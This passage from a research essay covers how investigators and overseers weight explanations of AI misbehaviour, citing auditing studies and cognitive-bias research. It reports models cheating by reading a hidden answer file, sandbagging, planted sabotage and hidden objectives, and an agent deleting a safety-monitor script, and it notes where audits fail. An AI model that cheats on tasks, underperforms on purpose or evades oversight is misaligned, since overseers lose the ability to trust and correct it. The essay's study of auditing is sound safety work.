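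Evidence can't support weights on two hypotheses about a model's motives if they predict different behavior only in a situation that nobody can stage. A model that would subvert its overseers only once it was certain they couldn't stop it would behave like a loyal one in every test. Test results therefore can't change the relative weights of these two hypotheses, and the investigator should tell the overseers that the weights come only from the prior.

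### Models without a settled motive

Anyone who puts weights on a model's motives also assumes that the model has a motive that lasts from one run to the next. Aditya and Gerson found a case where this is doubtful. They asked Kimi K2 Thinking to find a secret number by guessing, using a program that answered "higher" or "lower" but was right only 70% of the time. The program's code showed which file contained the number. In 76.8% of runs, Kimi cheated by reading that file.

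The runs split into two groups in the first few paragraphs of reasoning, before Kimi had made any guesses. Kimi cheated about 80% of the time in one group and hardly ever in the other. It cheated more often when its opening paragraphs focused on the rules and the grading than when they focused on the problem itself.

A related model, Kimi K2.5, cheated in only 6 of 99 runs. But when the researchers had the model continue from the first paragraph of one of those six, it cheated in 25 of 29 runs. Whether K2.5 cheats seems to depend heavily on how its response begins. An investigator who replays an incident from the middle of a transcript preserves the effect of the opening and could easily mistake it for a lasting trait.

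The model's own account was no more stable. When the researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking at the end of a run whether reading the file had been legitimate, it said yes 80% of the time, but it never said yes when they had it judge the same conduct as an outside observer.

The investigator can still use weights if she separates why the model acted as it did in this run from how often, and in what circumstances, it behaves the same way. She can measure the frequency and the circumstances. If an agent cheats in 6% of runs and a company runs it 1,000 times a week, the company should expect about 60 cases a week, whatever the agent's motive.

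She can also list "no stable motive" as a hypothesis. It predicts that the rate of misbehaviour will vary widely with changes in wording that shouldn't matter under any of the other motives. A model like this can still do serious damage, even if it turns against its overseers only after certain openings.

### Evidence that repeats itself

An investigator can go wrong even with good evidence if she counts it twice. Suppose she starts with a 10% probability that the agent deleted the script to evade oversight. In its chain of thought, she finds a remark saying that the script reports to the safety team, and she judges this remark four times as probable under evasion as under confusion. She then asks the agent what it knew about the script, and it answers that it knew the script was a monitor. She gives this answer a likelihood ratio of 4 as well.

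If the two findings are independent, she can multiply the ratios:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times 4 \times 4 \approx 1.78$$

These odds correspond to a probability of 64%. But the agent could read its own chain of thought when it answered, and may have repeated it. If so, the answer adds no evidence, the odds are 0.44 and the probability is 31%. For the hospital supplier, withdrawal became the cheapest response at 40%, so mistakenly counting the answer as new evidence could change the decision.

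The correct ratio for the second finding takes the first as given:

$$\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{remark, evasion})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{remark, confusion})}$$

Suppose an agent that had already written the remark would give this answer 95% of the time if it was evasive and 76% of the time if it was confused. The ratio is then 1.25 instead of 4, and the probability of evasion is about 36%.

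Investigators rarely know these figures, but they can often make the findings more independent. This investigator could delete the chain of thought and ask her question again. AISI did something similar when it gave Claude Opus 5 the tool outputs from the Mythos 5 incident without Mythos 5's reasoning. Using a different kind of evidence isn't always enough, as the activation readings of Mythos 5 showed.

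If she can't separate the findings, she can group those that may share a source and calculate the weights twice, once counting each group as one finding and once treating all the findings as independent. Here that gives a range of 31% to 64%. If the overseers would respond the same way at both ends, the dependence doesn't matter to them.

### Setting and revising the catch-all weight

The true explanation may not be on the list. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at AISI in which auditors had to work out which of five models were sandbagging. One model, code-named Yew, performed surprisingly badly and kept repeating commands that had already failed. The auditors put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%.

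Yew was a copy of a small, harmless model. The team that prepared it had added layers that did nothing, to make it look larger. Although the auditors had the original small model for comparison, they had expected Yew to be more capable and became suspicious when it wasn't.

To set a catch-all weight for causes like this, an investigator could start with how often the truth has been missing from similar lists. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide some figures in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour.

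When the agent could only chat with the model, its ten guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which generated varied texts for the model to complete, that rose to 58.0%, so all ten guesses were still wrong in 42% of runs.

The figure depended on how the researchers had trained the model. With the same tool, the truth was missing in only about 13% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. Someone investigating an incident also has the advantage of starting with a known act, while the AuditBench agent had to discover the behaviour. Even so, the 8% given to "something else" in the earlier ranked list looks low for a list made early in an investigation.

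Sheshadri and colleagues also found that better evidence didn't always lead to better guesses. Sometimes a tool produced relevant evidence, but the agent failed to turn it into a hypothesis. An investigator therefore shouldn't reduce the catch-all weight just because she has collected a lot of material.

The investigator should raise the catch-all's weight when a result is unlikely under every hypothesis on the list. Suppose, in the deleted-script case, she labels the script as the safety monitor, drops the ten-minute target and has the script record some other program. Each hypothesis predicts that one of these changes would stop the deletion, but the agent deletes the script anyway. The catch-all makes no prediction, so she treats deletion as 50% probable under it.

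| Hypothesis | Weight before | Probability of deletion | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 55% | 5% | 30% |
| Shortcut | 25% | 5% | 14% |
| Evasion | 12% | 10% | 13% |
| Something else | 8% | 50% | 43% |

The 50% is a guess. If she had used 20%, the catch-all would have risen to 24%. Either way, she should now look for new explanations instead of refining the old weights.

Suppose she then learns that a colleague's clean-up tool may have told the agent to delete the file. This hypothesis's prior has to come out of the original 8%, which covered every explanation she hadn't thought of. If she gives it 3 of the 8 points and thinks deletion would be 95% probable under it, its weight after the experiment is 27%, and 24% remains for explanations she still hasn't thought of.

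She could easily give the new hypothesis too much of the 8%, because she thought of it only after seeing the result it explains. She can test it better by checking a new prediction. If the tool was responsible, the agent should leave the script alone once she disconnects the tool.

### Investigations with a known answer

To check investigators' conclusions against the truth, researchers have built models with a known cause and asked people or AI agents to find it.

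Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* describes one such game, from 2025. One team trained a model to do whatever it believed would get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, even where the ratings were faulty. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing this. After some open-ended work, they saw one of the 52 odd behaviours it had learned and had to explain the root cause. Three of the four teams uncovered the hidden objective.

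Anthropic later built AI agents to do this kind of work and described them in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. According to *When AI Snitches*, an article by the software vendor Maxim AI, a single agent identified the correct root cause in only 10% to 13% of runs. When another agent combined the findings of many runs, the rate rose to 42%. If an agent had reported its conclusion from one run as "probably" right, that conclusion would usually have been wrong.

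In one run whose record Anthropic published, the agent had attributed the model's odd behaviours to commercial bias by turn 30. At turn 132, it blamed fictional research papers in the training data instead. By turn 779, it had settled on a much wider body of fabricated material, including false historical events, and the summary of the run gives this cause "95% confidence".

One run can't show whether 95% was too high, but the claim was also hard to score. It combined several sources of fabricated content, and the probability that all of them contributed can't be higher than the probability that the least likely one did. The summary also recommends further tests of whether some of the behaviours came from genuine material, which is hard to reconcile with 95% confidence.

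Most of these exercises are scored on whether the investigator finds the answer, regardless of the probability she attached to it. In AuditBench, the agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right, so it has no reason to say which one it believes. This fairly tests whether an investigator can produce a good list, but not whether she can judge how likely each guess is.

### How good were the auditors' probabilities?

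The auditors in AISI's game did have to state probabilities. In the first phase they read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' activations. In the second they could also train a model on one correct solution and see whether its scores jumped, as they should if the model was sandbagging. The table shows the overall probability of sandbagging they gave each model.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
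|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Not sandbagging | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Not sandbagging | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Not sandbagging | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the auditors wrote that they were confident Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. Their Brier score works out to 0.63. It improved to 0.45 in the second phase, but they would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% every time. The additional evidence corrected their views of Cedar and Maple but misled them about Oak, which sandbagged on only one of the tasks. They ran out of time before they could try the training method on that task.

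The rules probably made these figures worse. To win, the auditors had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and no more than 50% to the others. An auditor who believed the probability was 70% could win only by reporting a different number, and Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated for this reason. The other team had also designed the models to deceive the auditors, for example by giving harmless ones strange habits such as overusing double negatives.

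The auditor did much better in an easier game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. A researcher who carries out Anthropic's real audits had two hours to tell them apart, with help from an automated auditing agent. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model, so his Brier score was below about 0.10.

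On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. It produced about 2,100 transcripts, and its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. But its overall report left out the incriminating examples for the other two, and their average scores were close to those of the harmless models. A transcript in which a model writes that it has a hidden goal of sabotage should count heavily, however many ordinary transcripts there are.

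Neither team appears to have scored its auditors' probabilities in this way, and five models are far too few to measure calibration. Still, the gap between the two games suggests that an investigator who does well on models that don't conceal their motives may be badly overconfident about models that do.

Planted causes are also imperfect stand-ins for motives. In *Auditing games for sandbagging*, a commentary on the AISI game, Taylor and Bloom think their sandbagging models probably didn't see themselves as sandbagging. The models had learned to imitate a weaker model unless they received a password, which is structurally no different from a harmless model doing better with the right prompt. The auditors were therefore looking for a hidden ability more than an intention.

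Taylor and Bloom also distinguish finding a hidden objective, where auditors must choose among many hypotheses, from their own game, where auditors judged the evidence for a hypothesis set in advance. Investigators who write a ranked list have to do both, so a good record in one kind of game wouldn't be enough to justify their weights.

### Probabilities from AI investigators

AI agents may eventually write many of these reports, but there is little evidence on how well calibrated they are. In one test, researchers gave language models and people nine machine-learning codebases and sabotaged versions of each, and asked how likely each codebase was to contain sabotage. Given a sabotaged codebase and an unsabotaged one, the best auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious about 77% of the time. People with AI assistance did slightly worse.

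The auditors often found it easier to spot something suspicious than to decide whether it was deliberate or an honest mistake. An investigator of a model's motives has to make the same judgement. Gemini flagged almost everything as suspicious and often gave probabilities above 90% or below 20%, even though the researchers had told the models to be better calibrated and stay closer to 50%. A ranking that is right 77% of the time doesn't justify such extreme probabilities.

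Overseers could correct for this overconfidence if they had a record of how often the agent had been right. To build one, researchers could ask the AuditBench agent for a probability on each of its ten guesses and another for "none of these". The agent investigates each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, so a single set would produce 896 scored lists. These lists would cover only 14 behaviours, and many would repeat the same successes and mistakes, but they would give investigators a first measure of how much weight to leave for explanations they haven't thought of.

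## How people reason when several explanations are possible

The weights an investigator gives to competing explanations help her overseers only if they use all of them. Psychologists have studied for decades how people reason when they know that more than one explanation could be true. The participants were mostly students, online volunteers and doctors, and none was overseeing an AI model, so applying the results here takes some guesswork.

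### Predicting from the likeliest explanation

Murphy and Ross (1994) showed people drawings by several children, then asked about a new drawing, such as a triangle, without saying who had made it. Bob had drawn three of the five triangles on display, so nearly everyone guessed that he had drawn the new one, with about 60% confidence. When asked to predict its colour, they considered only the colours Bob had used, as if they were certain he had drawn it. They should also have given some weight to the colours the other children had used.

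Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015), in *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs*, tested whether people treat causal explanations the same way. In one puzzle, a lake had lost both its sculpin fish and its crayfish. One kind of snail could have caused both losses, or two other kinds could have caused one each. Most of the 112 people whose answers they analysed preferred the single cause in this and two similar puzzles. The researchers also asked how likely it was that bacteria had multiplied in the lake, and varied how often each explanation would lead to that.

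When the preferred explanation "usually" led to bacteria instead of "occasionally", the average estimate rose from 51% to 72%. When only the other explanation usually led to bacteria, the estimate was 49%, so people had ignored the change. In a second experiment, people first gave each explanation a probability. They gave the less likely one 34% on average, but changing what it predicted still made no difference to their estimates.

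The second experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Judging by how much people responded to the likelier explanation, correct reasoning would have raised the estimate by only about five points. The data were also only 1.4 times more probable if people's answers fell short of what their own probabilities implied than if they didn't. But *Belief digitization* (2020), by the same team, reported the pattern again across eight studies. Its title refers to the habit of treating an uncertain belief as either true or false.

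In five experiments, Murphy, Chen and Ross (2012, *Reasoning with uncertain categories*) found that most people based their predictions on the more likely of two categories, but a minority consistently combined the information from both.

This habit could make a ranked list of explanations no more useful than a single one. For the hospital supplier's ordering agent, the weighted chance of serious harm in the month after a patch was 7.7%. A manager who reasons only from the misread instruction will expect a 1% chance and patch the prompt, even if she remembers the 8% weight on subversion.

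### When people use the second possibility

Reminding people that they might be wrong doesn't seem to be enough to make them consider more than one possibility. In *Category-based predictions*, Ross and Murphy had people read stories in which an object could belong to either of two categories. People based their predictions on one category even when the researchers emphasised the uncertainty.

Stating the weights may not be enough either. Johnson and colleagues told one group that one cause had a 65% chance of being true and the other 35%, and this group also neglected the less likely cause. Another group, which was also told the probability of the effect under each cause, could do the calculation. For the supplier, this suggests the investigator should report the chance of harm under each explanation (1%, 10% and 60%) alongside the weights. A manager who reads only "8% subversion" has to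 work out for herself what subversion would mean for next month's orders.

Murphy and Ross, in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, developed a way to classify individual answers and found that people do sometimes use several categories. One remedy from this line of research that may also help is to ask people for the probability of each possibility and leave their answers on the screen while they make the prediction. In Johnson and colleagues' second experiment, people gave their probabilities on one page and made the prediction on the next, which may be one reason giving them didn't help.

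*Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports three studies in which participants neglected alternative causes when they reasoned from a cause to its effect, but not when they reasoned from an effect back to its cause. One study was of medical professionals and two were of undergraduates, and one of the undergraduate studies was about people's goals and actions. A manager who asks how likely the agent is to switch off its limit if it misreads an instruction may forget that the agent could also do so for other reasons. She is less likely to forget them if she starts from the switched-off limit and asks what caused it.

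### Explanations missing from the list

The weight each explanation gets can depend on how someone divides the list of explanations, whether the investigator assigns the weights or the overseers have to supply their own.

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, showed mechanics a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how many of 100 failures belonged to each of its seven main branches. Other mechanics saw a tree with three of the branches missing. They should have put all the failures from those branches under "other problems", but that category grew only half as much as it should have.

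Expertise reduces this error but does not eliminate it. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still put too little into the "all other problems" category.

An investigator could make the same mistake with her catch-all hypothesis. Suppose she has overlooked three explanations that she would have given 24% in total, and would give 6% to everything else not on her list. Her catch-all should then be 30%. If she moves only half of the 24 points to the catch-all, as the mechanics did, she will give it 18% and spread the other 12 points over the explanations she listed, making each look better supported than it is.

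Doctors showed a similar effect in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995). The researchers gave 59 hospital doctors the same description of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the long one.

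Tversky and Koehler argue in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" seems more likely than "death due to an accident", because spelling out the possibilities reminds people of some they had overlooked and draws attention to the rest.

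The theory predicts that probabilities will add up to 100% when there are only two possibilities, but to more than that when people judge each of several possibilities separately. Redelmeier and colleagues tested both predictions by asking about a 67-year-old heart attack patient. Each of 52 experienced physicians judged the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years, and the four average probabilities added up to 164%. Some medical students put his chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78%, and others put his chance of dying during it at 21%, for a total of 99%. However, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% for two possibilities in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

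People may also take a listed explanation more seriously because they assume somebody had a reason to list it. Redelmeier and colleagues thought this assumption could explain only part of the effect, since the physicians judging the heart attack patient knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. In a report on an AI model, the assumption would often be sensible, because an investigator shouldn't list an explanation she considers absurd.

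### Splitting misalignment into three

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* found that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares for each listed event, probably because people start from equal shares and adjust too little. If a report has one entry for "mistake" but splits "misalignment" into recklessness, biased reasoning and subversion, this suggests that readers who have to supply their own weights will lean towards giving each entry a quarter, and misalignment three quarters in total.

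Suppose a manager starts by giving every explanation on a list the same probability. If the list has two entries, "misalignment" and "mistake", she starts with misalignment at 50%, but if misalignment is split into three entries, she starts at 75%. Suppose also that the evidence, properly weighed, supports 20%, and that she moves two-thirds of the way from her starting point to that figure. She will end up at 30% with the first list and about 38% with the second. A developer could lower the figure by keeping misalignment as one entry and splitting "mistake" into a misread instruction, a lack of ability and a faulty test environment. The manager would then start at 25% and end up at about 22%.

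The layout can also affect how important an explanation seems when the list gives no probabilities. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people considered a branch of the fault tree more important when it appeared as two separate branches. Asking for ranges instead of single figures doesn't solve the problem, because *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same bias in people's upper and lower estimates.

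Ding and Feldman (2025) judged their replication of the bias towards equal shares mostly successful, though the effects were weaker than in the original. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* repeated four studies by Fox and Rottenstreich from 2003 with 603 online participants. In one question, some people estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, while others estimated the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The two wordings mean the same thing, but the first suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven.

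The evidence that a list's layout changes what people choose is less secure. In the original study, 23% of people chose a riskier bet over a safer option under one wording, compared with 11% under the other. Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for that result. *Partition dependence in consumer choice* tested whether dividing sweets among bowls in different ways changed which ones people took, and found no effect on adults in three experiments. But Ding and Feldman mention another replication of the original research that succeeded.

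Redelmeier and colleagues did find an effect on a medical decision. They described a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did. The difference is about nine students, which is too few to rely on heavily. A badly divided list of explanations will probably distort overseers' probability estimates, but it is unclear how often it would change their decisions.

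### When one explanation is ruled out

New evidence should change the probabilities of several explanations at once. Robinson and Hastie (1985) gave people murder mysteries and asked for the probability that each suspect was guilty. After each clue, people tended to change the probability of one suspect and leave the others alone. Even when a clue eliminated a suspect, they often left the rest unchanged. Van Wallendael (1989) found the same when new suspects were added.

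Suppose a test rules out a misread instruction as the explanation for the ordering agent's behavior, and the result was equally probable whether the agent was reckless or subversive. The probabilities of recklessness and subversion should then rise in proportion, from 22% and 8% to about 73% and 27%. An overseer who reasons like the readers of the murder mysteries will still put subversion at 8%, less than a third of what it should be.

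A different mistake would lead the supplier's managers to overstate the risk. Fox and Levav found in *Partition–Edit–Count* that people typically strike out the possibilities that new information excludes, count the rest and treat them as equally likely. The managers would then put recklessness and subversion at 50% each. Withdrawal becomes the cheapest response once the probability of subversion reaches 40%, so they would withdraw the agent. At the correct probability of 27%, they should keep the agent and retrain it.

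### Considering an alternative, or ten

Investigators usually know what the model did before they start work, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the research, Roese and Vohs (2012) list a narrow focus on one causal story among the consequences of the bias. They conclude that encouraging people to consider other causal explanations can reduce the bias.

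In three experiments reported in *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) asked people to explain hypothetical outcomes. They found that explaining any plausible alternative reduced bias, even if it wasn't the opposite of what someone believed. They attributed this to people going on to imagine further possibilities. So an investigator who is convinced that the ordering agent is subversive might become less certain just by working out how a reckless agent would have produced the same log, without having to argue that the agent is loyal.

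Trying to think of many alternatives can increase hindsight bias rather than reduce it. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten found it difficult and showed more hindsight bias, presumably because they took the difficulty as a sign that few other outcomes were possible.

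In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased the bias, unless people blamed the difficulty of listing them on their own lack of knowledge, in which case the trend reversed. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* also reports this backfire effect. Sanna and Schwarz worked on all three papers, so the papers are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

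If the effect is real, it is a bigger danger for the investigator than for her readers, because she is the one who has to come up with the alternatives. A reporting template that required ten hypotheses could leave her more confident in her first one. She could reduce this risk by asking colleagues for one or two explanations each. If she runs out of ideas, she should also consider that she may not know enough about the agent to think of more.

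### Length, grouping and wording

None of these experiments gives an ideal length for a list. A very short list can lead readers to give the catch-all too little weight, while a long one takes effort to produce and gives readers more to ignore. A reasonable compromise is to list separately the explanations that would change what the overseers do, and to name a few others inside the catch-all. "Something else, such as an instruction from another agent or a fault in the ordering software" should get a more realistic weight than "other", though vivid examples could make that weight too high.

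Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. In a report on a model, that means not dividing misalignment into three explanations while treating mistake as one. Sometimes the investigator has to divide them unevenly, because recklessness and subversion need different responses and every kind of mistake might need the same one. She can then assign total weights to mistake and misalignment before dividing each total among the specific explanations. She could also ask a colleague to weight the same explanations grouped differently. If the colleague's total for misalignment is much higher or lower than hers, the grouping may have caused the difference.

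Counts may work better than percentages, since Tversky and Koehler found that separately judged possibilities exceeded their proper total by less when people estimated frequencies. The mechanics estimated frequencies too and still went wrong, so counts are only a partial remedy. For the ordering agent, the investigator could ask the managers to imagine 1,000 agents with the same record and show what would happen in the month after a patch:

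| Explanation | Agents out of 1,000 | Agents that do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake (misread instruction) | 700 | 7 |
| Misalignment, of which: | 300 | 70 |
| Recklessness | 220 | 22 |
| Subversion | 80 | 48 |
| **All agents** | **1,000** | **77** |

Because the multiplication is already done in the table, the managers can see that most of the harm comes from the smallest group. If a later test rules out a misread instruction, the investigator should send them a new table instead of a note that one explanation has been ruled out. With the weights recalculated, about 733 of the 1,000 agents would be reckless and 267 subversive, and 233 would do serious harm.

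## Trials of advice that shows one candidate or several

An overseer who reads a report works from explanations that an investigator has already chosen. Researchers in other fields have tested how people decide when an adviser gives them one candidate answer or several. The advisers were mostly AI tools, and the people they advised were doctors, fingerprint examiners and online volunteers. None of these people was judging why a model had misbehaved, so the evidence is indirect.

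### One diagnosis or five

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without help. The others read advice from GPT-4, now an old system, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

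Radiologists who saw only the diagnosis got 5.0 percentage points more cases right than those without help, and those who saw the list got 2.5 points more. Both gains could be due to chance. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning got 12.2 points more, the only clear improvement.

The list did worst when GPT-4's first answer was wrong. Between 63% and 80% of the radiologists who saw the list gave that answer anyway, depending on whether the justification was sound, even though they could see four alternatives. Only 25% to 31% of those who saw just the diagnosis gave the wrong answer, as did 30% of those who saw the step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options seems complete, so doctors stop looking beyond it, much as the mechanics did with the pruned fault tree.

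The list was at a disadvantage, though, because its first answer was right in 65% of cases, compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis and 80% for the reasoned one. The figures on wrong advice therefore come from seven cases for the list and five for the bare diagnosis, and the wrong advice in those seven may have been harder to recognize as wrong. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the list group did best, at 95.8%, compared with 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 77.6% without help. But this subset excludes the cases where the formats gave different answers, and the choice of format could have mattered most in those cases.

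Some of the radiologists would also have reached the same wrong answer unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens with family doctors. Thirteen doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI tool displayed a list of possible diagnoses and updated it during the conversation. In the others, the tool still produced suggestions but the doctor couldn't see them. When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and most of the agreement would apparently have occurred anyway.

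Doctors who saw the list included the right diagnosis among their own top three in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3%. They put it first in 57%, up from 47.8%, but that increase could be due to chance. The list may therefore have helped doctors consider the right diagnosis more than it helped them choose it. The trial had no group that saw only one suggestion. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the tool.

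*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023), an older trial, also measured whether doctors' lists included the right diagnosis. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 difficult cases. Their top ten included the right diagnosis in 36.1% of cases without tools, 44.4% when they could search for information and 51.7% with help from a language model. The model's own list included it in 59.1%, so the clinicians presumably discarded some right answers.

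In everyday use, clinicians often choose a diagnosis that an AI tool lists, but not first. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 review, cites a study of 102,059 online consultations. The clinician's diagnosis was on the AI tool's list in 84.2% of them and at the top in 60.9%. Because nobody varied what the clinicians saw, these figures don't show how much the list influenced them.

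### When the only suggestion is wrong

Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists resisted a wrong single diagnosis fairly well, but other radiologists have not. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. An AI suggested one rating for each mammogram, and some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

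*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in pathology, where wrong advice overturned correct first assessments at a rate of 7%. Participants made their own assessment before they saw the tool's, which may have protected them. But the two experiments used different tasks and measures, so this order is only one possible reason for the difference. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make their effects worse.

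An adviser could reduce the harm from wrong suggestions by staying silent when in doubt. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was contributing to a patient's breathing failure. Withholding doubtful predictions reduced the harm from over-reliance, but clinicians missed more illness. The researchers decided what to withhold by checking the predictions against the known diagnoses, which an investigator can't do. An investigator who leaves subversion out of her report because the evidence is thin could cause the same kind of error if the supplier's managers take her silence to mean there is nothing to worry about.

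### A probability for every diagnosis

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and their colleagues tested how probabilities from an AI tool affect diagnosis. They asked 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them dermatologists, to assign images of skin lesions to one of seven diagnoses, first alone and then with the tool. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the tool gave a probability for each diagnosis, but did not improve when it gave only the probability that the lesion was malignant.

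This doesn't quite compare one candidate with several, because three of the seven diagnoses were malignant and a doctor can't tell from a malignancy score which of the three is right. Tschandl and Rinner think such a score may still suit a yes-or-no decision, like whether to take a biopsy.

The hospital supplier would have a similar problem with a report that gave only a 30% probability of misalignment, because the best fix depends on the kind of misalignment. If all of the 30% is recklessness, patching the prompt has the lowest expected cost, at 6.7. If all of it is subversion, retraining has the lowest, at 25. A single figure can still be enough for other decisions.

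The probabilities moved people towards the tool's top choice. Those who changed their diagnosis nearly always switched to it, and they switched more often when the tool rated it much more probable than their own. People typically kept a different diagnosis only if the tool had ranked it second or third. A manager who privately suspects subversion may likewise keep suspecting it if the report lists it as a possibility, and stop if the report doesn't.

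The researchers then altered the tool so that it gave the highest probability to a random wrong diagnosis. Although people still saw all seven probabilities, a median gain in accuracy of 9.5 points became a median loss of 6.3, and experts lost accuracy too.

One small part of the study looked at what doctors would do as well as what they believed. Eleven dermatologists reconsidered suspicious lesions that they had already treated or monitored, without knowing that the cases were their own. When they saw the probabilities, they switched from cutting out the lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions.

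### Lists that grow with uncertainty

The radiologists' list always had five entries, even when the case was obvious. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, varies the length of the list so that it contains the truth at a rate the user chooses, such as 95%. Suppose an investigator has 99 solved incidents and has given a probability to every candidate explanation of each. She scores each incident as one minus the probability she gave the true explanation, so a higher score means a worse judgment. She sorts the scores and takes the 95th smallest as her cut-off, because 95% of 100 (the 99 solved incidents plus one new one) is 95. If the cut-off is 0.90, she lists every explanation of a new incident that has a probability of at least 10%, which is one minus 0.90. If one explanation has a probability of 95%, she lists it alone, and if three have about a third each, she lists all three. As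 long as the new incidents are of the same kind as the solved ones, her lists will contain the truth at least 95% of the time on average, even if her probabilities are badly calibrated.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether the varying length helps people. Online participants identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, emotions in internet comments, or the type of thing a name referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the three answers an AI tool rated most likely, and 50 saw a conformal list. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but the conformal lists were shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 entries.

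People did moderately better with the conformal lists than with the fixed ones in all three tasks. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with fixed ones. Accuracy fell to 56.9% when a new group used slightly longer conformal lists, averaging 2.8 entries instead of 2.5. The conformal lists helped most when they had only one entry, which favours naming a single explanation whenever the evidence is strong enough.

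The lists sometimes did harm. People who saw them tended to do worse than people without help on objects the tool was poor at recognising, such as bandages and batteries. In two of the three tasks, the tool's first answer was right more often than the people it was helping. The trial had no group that saw only the first answer, so it doesn't show whether a variable list beats a single suggestion.

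For *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues asked 600 people to label images, choosing from 1,000 categories. Participants saw no suggestions, the AI tool's first answer, its top ten, or a conformal list. On ordinary images, the conformal lists gave no advantage and sometimes lowered accuracy. They helped on images distorted with effects such as blur, snow and frost, which the tool had not been trained to handle.

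On the easy, ordinary test images, the tool's first answer was always right, so a longer list only added wrong answers. On the hardest distorted images, its first answer was right for one in ten, and its top ten answers included the right one for two in ten. The conformal lists included the right answer for nine in ten, but averaged 91 entries. An investigator facing an unfamiliar kind of incident may likewise need to list more explanations, even if her first choice seems convincing.

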